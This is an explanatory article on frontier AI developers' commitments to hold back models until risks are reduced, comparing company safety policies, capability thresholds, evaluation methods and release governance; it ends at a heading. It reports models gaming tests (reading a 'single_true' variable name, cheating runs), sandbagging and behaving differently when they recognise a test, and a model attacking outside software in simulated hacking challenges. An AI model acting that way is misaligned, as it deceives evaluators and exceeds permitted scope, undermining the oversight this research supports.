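# Frontier AI developers' commitments to delay a model's release until its risks are reduced, and their limits

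## What a commitment to hold back a model is and where it came from

A release-gating commitment is an AI developer's promise not to deploy a model until the developer has reduced the model's risk to a stated level. Companies make these promises in frontier AI safety policies, published documents that explain how they test their most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and what they do about the risks they find. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) commits the company to holding back any model whose abilities cross a threshold it calls "High" until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the resulting risks.

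The promise covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not apply to a model that writes convincing spam or gives bad medical advice, although OpenAI has other measures for harms of that size.

### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters and train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Most of the policies therefore treat theft of the weights as a danger separate from anything customers do.

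Deployment means putting a model to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates external deployment, in which people and organisations outside the company get access, from internal deployment, in which OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. Both follow a research stage, during which the model stays inside a sealed-off computing environment.

The logic of the commitment runs in four steps:

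1. The developer describes a dangerous ability, ideally before any model has it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for instance, concerns help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats.
2. It tests each new frontier model for that ability. Such a test is an evaluation.
3. If the model has the ability, or may have it, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model.
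4. It judges the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains with the safeguards in place, and releases the model only if that risk is acceptable.

Testers try to bring out everything a model can do, which is called elicitation. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper reproduces OpenAI's rule for elicitation, which is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds and to give it the best supporting software available. Otherwise, a model trained to decline questions about weapons would score low even if it knew the answers. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, sorts safeguards into measures that limit what a model can do, shape how it behaves, detect and interrupt misuse,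 or control who gets access, along with support from the wider ecosystem.

Developers test a model with its safeguards off, then assess it with them on to decide whether to release it. The commitment never applies if the tests miss an ability that should trigger it, so the developer releases the model like any other. If the developer misjudges the safeguards, it releases the model with inadequate ones.

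Developers make the commitment depend on what tests show a model can do, because they cannot fully predict a new model's abilities. Around the time of the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A carmaker could not rely on last year's crash tests. It would have to check every new model for such powers and decide beforehand what to do if it found one.

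### Origins, 2023 to 2024

The idea came from outside the large companies. METR dates the concept to its own work in 2023, while Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The two accounts are consistent, since METR began as that center's evaluations team.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a policy of this kind. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023 and confined it to catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, the company called one commitment perhaps the most notable: to pause scaling, or delay the deployment of new models, or both, whenever its ability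 to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level. (An AI Safety Level is a grade of protection that rises with a model's capability.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restates the company's 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". An outsider with enough access could check compliance with the earlier wording against a list of procedures, but checking compliance with the later wording requires someone to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

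OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which set unusually definite rules for holding back a model. OpenAI (2023) planned to grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It would run the same evaluations before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if its grade after safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if the grade was "high" or below.

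Version 2 instead uses the threshold to describe what the model can do, and a separate judgement about the safeguards determines whether it is released. There is a fair case for the change, since a low score from a model that refuses test questions is little evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of it. But outsiders can hold a company to a grade more easily than to the word "sufficiently".

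Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the third developer to announce such a policy, on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the policy as preparation for risks beyond those of existing models. Version 1.0 (Google DeepMind, 2024) set "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted seven of these levels. The first autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The laboratory planned its tests with a margin, so that a model would not reach a level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

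Four days after that announcement, the promise became close to an industry norm when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They came from the United States, Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

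The text includes all four steps. Companies are to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, assess whether a model has breached them, explain how they will mitigate the risk, and go ahead only if they assess that the residual risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the signatories commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

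The Seoul commitments are strongly worded but voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. Seoul added a shared form that let outsiders compare one company's commitments with another's.

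### Twelve policies compared

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, some ten months after the French summit, twelve of them had published a policy on severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

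In its comparison of the twelve policies, updated that month, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Six have both. The table summarizes the clauses METR collected. A dash means METR did not count the policy.

| Developer | Holding back deployment | Halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (v2.2) | If required safeguards are missing and interim measures fall short, withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one | Pause training of comparable models until security for the weights meets the standard |
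| OpenAI (v2) | No deployment at High until risks are "sufficiently minimized"; company leadership decides | Halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind (v3.0) | Proceed if the company deems the risk acceptable, with examples of when it would | Same test |
| Meta | Do not release at High risk | Stop at Critical risk if mitigation fails |
| G42 | Restrict deployment if the necessary safeguards are out of reach | Pause if the necessary security is out of reach |
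| Microsoft | Pause until mitigation practices catch up with the risk | Same clause |
| Amazon | Do not deploy past a threshold until safeguards are adequate | – |
| Naver | Deploy only if safeguards have proven effective | – |
| xAI | Deploy if the model scores within set limits on two tests | – |
| Magic | – | Halt if tests for dangerous abilities are not ready; in the worst case, pause until the danger is contained |
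| NVIDIA | – | Have mechanisms to pause "when necessary" |
| Cohere | – | – |

The totals combine very different promises. Amazon says it will not release a model unless a stated condition is met. Google DeepMind describes when it would consider a risk acceptable, but it introduces the conditions with "for example", so the list is not exhaustive. xAI sets numerical thresholds, which makes its clause the easiest to check, but one of them only requires the model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. NVIDIA is counted in the total for development because it mentions mechanisms, but it doesn't say what would trigger them.

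Some of the classification is also debatable. METR leaves Magic, a small developer of coding models, out of the nine, but Magic wrote that safeguards "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use" once its tests show a dangerous ability. A generous reading would count this as a tenth release gate. The counts of nine and eight are therefore only a rough guide to how common such clauses are.

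The rows above also describe the policies at one point in time. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November, so the Anthropic row describes a policy no longer in force. Google DeepMind (2025) issued its third version in September 2025 and moved to version 3.1, which added another class of capability level, on 17 April 2026. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with new laws in California and Europe, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

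OpenAI is revising that framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI considered it a poor fit for the systems it was now building. Version 2 still appears to be the current public text.

Longer frameworks have not necessarily contained firmer promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, but still found that they had "weak teeth". It said the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

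### Delaying a release, pausing training and overseeing a model in use

These policies are often described as promises to "pause", which can mean either delaying a model's release or pausing its training. A company that delays a release may keep training the model and using it internally, while a company that pauses training stops making the model more capable, whether or not it planned to release it. OpenAI separates the two by capability level. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, regardless of release plans.

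The policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, shows most clearly why a developer might commit to both holding back release and pausing development. G42 holds back release if safeguards against misuse by customers fall short, and pauses development if security for the model's weights falls short. Holding back release prevents customers from misusing the model, but thieves can still steal the weights. METR adds that developers can detect and correct some problems only during training, such as a model that pretends to share its developer's aims while under observation.

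Events in 2026 showed that a commitment to pause training is separate from a commitment to hold back a finished model. In November, OpenAI said it had taken both steps, pausing internal training and holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and described them as distinct. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This would make continuing training a separate decision from release, with its own evidence. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. A commitment covering only release could not have caused this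 delay, because the models did not yet exist. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

A third kind of obligation is to oversee a model in use, which starts roughly where the release gate stops. The developer keeps collecting evidence about how people use the model, retests it when something changes, and restricts or withdraws it if the earlier judgement turns out to be wrong. Several of the twelve policies include some of these duties. Naver wrote that it should deploy only with proven safeguards and then "keep an eye on the systems even after deployment". Google DeepMind undertook to reassess new versions of a model that show a material gain in capability, until it retires the model or deploys a stronger one. These duties are separate from the release gate, so a company bound only by the gate has met its commitment if it made an honest judgement at launch, even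 if users find a way around the safeguards a week later.

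## The thresholds and tests that bring a model under the commitment

A developer's promise to hold back a model takes effect only once the developer has found the model dangerous enough. Developers mark that point with capability thresholds, which describe something a model could do, or help a person do, that would make severe harm more likely. The table gives three companies' thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

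| Developer and version | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (v2, April 2025) | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
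| Anthropic (v2.2, May 2025) | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Upper level: substantially strengthens the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | No threshold; the company listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate further |
| Google DeepMind (v3.0, September 2025) | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

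OpenAI and Anthropic have similar lower thresholds for biology. Both concern a person with some technical training who could not make a weapon alone. OpenAI counts only help beyond what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as ordinary AI tools improve. Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, so the company cannot tell from a test score alone whether a model meets them. It also needs to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

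The companies differ more in cybersecurity. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, hacking ability alone would not have taken a model across any threshold. OpenAI has two cyber levels, and its models reached both in 2026.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity

Attackers break into computer systems by finding a flaw in the software (a vulnerability) and building an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Hardened software has extra defences, so an attacker usually has to combine several exploits into a chain.

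Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. It can do this either by running a whole attack by itself on a "reasonably hardened" target, or by finding and exploiting, without human help, the kinds of vulnerability that matter in real attacks. Good evidence of the first ability would be a model that starts outside a defended practice network and reaches a target deep inside it without human help. Good evidence of the second would be a steady supply of working exploits for software that organisations use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a middle tier of cyber risk in nearly the same words but gives more concrete examples, including long stealthy campaigns, short aggressive ones, and enough consistency to scale up damage or avoid discovery.

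Critical also has two conditions, either of which is enough. A model equipped with tools meets the first if it finds zero-days and builds working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention. It meets the second if it devises and executes a novel attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. High covers models that make existing kinds of attack cheaper and more frequent, while Critical covers models that pose threats with no ready precedent.

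The definitions contain no numbers, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much defence makes a target "reasonably hardened". Tests therefore have to help determine whether a model meets the definitions, but they quickly become less useful as models improve. For the High level, OpenAI relied partly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By the following September, OpenAI had retired the exercise because its models had saturated it, scoring so well that the results no longer distinguished between strong models.

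### From the choice of tests to a finding

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model.

Every covered model then goes through automated tests on proxies, which are tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each proxy in advance, and a score above it suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, or ask for a deep dive. A deep dive may include red-teaming (specialists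 trying to get dangerous help out of the model), laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

OpenAI calls the final comparison a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the group can discount a high score from a bad test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of these assessments in detail. OpenAI assessed Astra, which it released in September 2026, in both biology and cybersecurity.

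#### Biology: proxies, refusals and expert scores

Letting a novice try to build a weapon with a model's help would be unethical, so OpenAI tests for the risk indirectly. It reasons that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn by doing and seldom write down. It therefore tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. For three of the four tests, it set the indicative threshold at about the level of the 80th-percentile expert.

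| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31%, from 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54%, from 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80%, the experts' consensus answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
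| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4%, from 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

To account for elicitation, OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer in the last column, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows. In the hands-on test, this adjustment raises Astra's score from 63.3% (38 of 60), well below the threshold, to 90% (54 of 60), above it. The 16 questions that make up the difference are refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Leaving them out would give 38 of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold.

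SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks and supplied the virology questions, ran its own tests on pre-release versions of Astra. It leaves refused questions out of its scoring, and Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test, between OpenAI's two figures. The choice of method makes no difference here, since all three scores are far above 31%.

The human benchmarks are less reliable. Astra scored higher on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones, but much of the difference in outcome comes from the experts' results (36.4% against 54%), so the make-up of two small panels matters about as much as the model's answers. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests are saturated. It treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution because the model crossed three of the four thresholds, and said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

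For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and included results from a version of Astra that does not refuse requests. In one test, the model predicts how single changes to a well-studied human protein alter its function. Astra scored 0.40, against an indicative threshold of 0.60. It also fell below the thresholds on the other three tests, and OpenAI found that it had not reached Critical. The company admits that three of the four thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary.

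Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In an older biology test that OpenAI was about to retire, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true".

#### Cybersecurity: from benchmarks to real software

Elicitation is different in cybersecurity, where models seldom work from a single question. Their performance depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model run tools and keep going through a long task. A weaker scaffold would make the same model look less capable. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, therefore reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best.

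OpenAI began with automated tests of Astra. ExploitBench asks a model to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from the following year and exploited that instead.

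According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two zero-days, a result that contamination cannot explain.

For the deep dive, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a real browser and a real operating-system kernel, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that take on parts of the job). The experts monitored safety but could not offer ideas or direct the research, because the Critical definition requires a model to work without human intervention. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain for the browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version and asked Astra to adapt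 its exploit, which took another 12 hours. A strict reader might count that request as a small human intervention. In the kernel test, Astra got from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

Irregular's results for Astra suggest the same. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

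OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. But the expert assessment it describes covers two targets, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the outside tester's results against the hardest targets were negative. OpenAI could have defended a finding of "not reached" by reading its definition literally. It chose the more cautious reading, which seems right because a model that can break one modern browser unaided is close to being able to break several.

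### Three possible findings

OpenAI reported different cybersecurity findings for models released less than a year apart. It described GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. That launch, in February 2026, was the first to trigger OpenAI's cyber safeguards for the High level.

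GPT-5.6 Sol was rated "not reached" for the next level up. According to OpenAI, the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out attacks autonomously from start to finish. OpenAI also reported that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model identified bugs and exploit building blocks but did not produce a complete working chain by itself "under the conditions tested".

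OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after a few days of internal tests the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September, after the expert assessments were done, OpenAI said that Astra had "reached" it.

#### Why "cannot rule out" counts as reached

OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since attackers will have more time and will invent better scaffolds. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a score just below an indicative threshold is hardly any evidence. The OpenAI governance framework also cautions that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. A wide range of results therefore establishes neither that a model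 has reached a threshold nor that it hasn't, and a developer needs a default for those cases.

The default should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If a developer wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, customers wait longer or run into needless refusals, and the company can correct the error later. The opposite mistake gives anyone with an account access to a dangerous ability. Developers also need weeks or months to build and test safeguards, so a company that waits for proof of danger will have a finished model without safeguards. OpenAI's framework provides for work on safeguards to start once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Axios reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

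#### What the precaution costs

Precautions at the Critical level use substantial computing power and can delay research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the "cannot rule out" finding, estimates that its monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. OpenAI already required this monitoring for training and test runs in which its strongest models used tools. Because of the finding, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra. A significant number of research workloads were still on hold at that point, until staff could move them to more secure systems.

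Safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. They may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious link to hacking. Security professionals who want the model's full abilities have to wait for access through a special programme. These restrictions sacrifice some safety as well as convenience, because defenders could use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

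Once a company treats models as High on suspicion, outsiders can no longer tell from the label what a model can do. GPT-5.3-Codex would have the same label as a model that had clearly crossed the threshold. The company also has less reason to run the slow, expensive study that would determine whether a model has crossed it, since the result would change little in practice.

OpenAI has not stated how much doubt about a model's abilities is enough to place it in a higher risk category. It could say of almost any strong model that it cannot rule out some dangerous ability. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, even though it conceded that benchmark scores miss some of the ways people may use a model or combine it with other software. The reasoning may well be sound, because a model that never completed an exploit chain differs from one that scores near the top of every test. But unless OpenAI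 states at least a rough probability, outsiders cannot check whether it applies the same standard to every model.

### How much a clean test record can prove

If a developer runs 300 trials of a model and sees no failures, such as harmful answers or unauthorised actions, the true failure rate may still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could be.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n. (It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

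A 1% failure rate means up to 10,000 failures in a million requests comparable to the tested ones, and a popular model handles enormous numbers of requests. To lower the limit to one failure per million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work with Astra in place of the original model, and used an automated monitor to look for actions that formed part of a broader harmful plan. It found none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 55 per million tasks. This is a much stronger result than 300 trials could give, but it holds only for tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, and only if the monitor reliably detects such actions.

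The word "comparable" matters because ordinary users send a mixture of requests that a developer can sample, while an attacker looks for whatever makes the model fail and tries again after each refusal. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Small samples also cause problems for capability findings, where the developer's concern is that the model will succeed. Ten unsuccessful attempts to break a browser would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. Automated questions can be repeated thousands of times, but expert-led assessments, which bear most directly on the Critical threshold, can take a day or more per attempt.

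### Results that depend on how testers score them

Running more trials cannot fix a test if people disagree about what counts as success. METR had this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its standard measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

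The estimate is lower if cheating runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a policy set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the same test runs would put the model far below or far above it, depending on how those runs were counted. Even careful testers therefore cannot use this measurement to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

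Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when a test measures useful work, because an employer would not accept the result. It is less clearly right when a test measures danger, since a real attacker doesn't care whether the model got in by the intended route. OpenAI's own cyber tests differ on this. In ExploitGym, a collection of 869 exploit challenges, a run counts only if the model used the assigned vulnerability. In the ExploitBench task where Astra fell back on a flaw it remembered, the model did gain control of the target, and OpenAI gives the case as a reason to think the score is inflated. Both choices make sense for measuring skill with unfamiliar flaws, but a model that remembers old flaws and tries them when stuck is also useful to an attacker.

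The wording of a task can change a result just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. When AISI told the model more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500. Neither figure is the model's true rate of misconduct, because that rate depends on how clearly users write their instructions.

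### Models that recognise a test

These tests are reliable only if a model behaves in them as it would in use, and developers have known for some time that it may not. OpenAI's framework uses the term "sandbagging" for one form of this problem, in which a model responds to tests in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. The framework calls for finding elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, using a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

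Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied the problem with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers trained OpenAI's models to read and reason about written rules against covert behaviour, such as hiding or distorting information, and then tested them in a wide range of situations that gave them opportunities for it. They also read the models' chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers, for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In an experimental training run, the share of cases with such signs rose from 2% to 20.6%.

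Covert actions became much rarer after the training, but the models also became more aware that they were being tested, which made the drop hard to interpret. The researchers therefore altered the chains of thought to add or remove the recognition of a test. Models misbehaved less when they took the situation for a test and more when they did not, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

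The rates were higher in 2026, though they come from different tests than the 2025 rates and do not form a single trend with them. Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. OpenAI reports that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the first of these settings.

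Realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. In OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had expressed this awareness. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, so expressed awareness does not explain the whole improvement. This check cannot detect cases where a model suspects a test but does not write that down.

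In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. Its attacks on outside targets would be much less alarming if it made them only after correctly working out that the targets were not real. AISI could not tell whether this was the case, and it noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of an environment as simulated before taking harmful actions in real incidents.

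So far this evidence bears mainly on tests of conduct, meaning how a model behaves. The High and Critical thresholds rest on tests of ability, and a working browser exploit proves ability whether or not the model recognized the test. Test awareness therefore casts more doubt on a finding of "not reached" than on a finding of "reached", because "not reached" depends on the model having performed as well as it could.

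### Time and access for outside testers

Outside organisations could in principle correct a developer's blind spots or its bias towards its own product. OpenAI's framework commits the company to working with third parties on capability evaluations only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

Astra had several outside testers, and their access varied widely. SecureBio got versions of the model that do not refuse, with the production filters switched off, which is close to the best possible access for testing dangerous knowledge. Apollo had three days with the model, and on two of them it had high-volume access and could read the chain of thought. It never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low counts of misbehaviour it found were weak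 evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the rate of test awareness was high.

AISI also reported limited testing time. It examined how easily people could follow and monitor Astra's reasoning, but did not finish the part covering long tasks with tools. In some of its long cyber simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from the interface AISI used.

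OpenAI's own browser assessment illustrates how tight these windows are. Astra took 41 hours on a single target, including the extra work on the public version. A tester with three days could finish one run of that length and have 31 hours left. Running several attempts in parallel would increase the sample size, but it would not give testers time to study why an attempt failed, build a better scaffold and try again, as an attacker with months of access could.

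## How a developer decides that the risk is low enough

Once a developer finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough and then decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, different people handle these two steps.

### From test results to a release at OpenAI

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI bases the decision on two documents. It uses the test results in the Capabilities Report to determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If the model does, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must reach. They then assess the remaining risk and note any important limits of their evidence.

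Harm can come from a malicious user who gets dangerous help, or from a misaligned model, which causes harm by itself because its aims differ from what its developer intended. Against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses to help and that jailbreaks (tricks for getting round its refusals) fail. It can also argue that monitoring catches abusers before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each plausible route to harm that OpenAI knows of, at least one of these arguments has to hold. Evidence might include how much effort expert testers need to break the refusals, how fast staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection. In 2023, OpenAI planned to rerun the capability tests with the safeguards on, an approach it now calls flawed.

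OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers the model's abilities, the ways they could cause harm, the evidence on the safeguards, and what other companies' models already make possible. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

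The group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes final decisions within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

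The board can stop a release, but OpenAI doesn't need its approval to go ahead. If the board reverses the decision after launch, it may be too late, because withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. Having a single decision-maker at least makes it clear who is responsible. The arrangement would be stronger if the advisers were not appointed by the leadership they advise.

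The staff who gather the evidence have no guaranteed independence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum size for such a team, so a reorganisation would not in itself break it.

OpenAI employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. For major releases, the company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that leadership had overruled the group.

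### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

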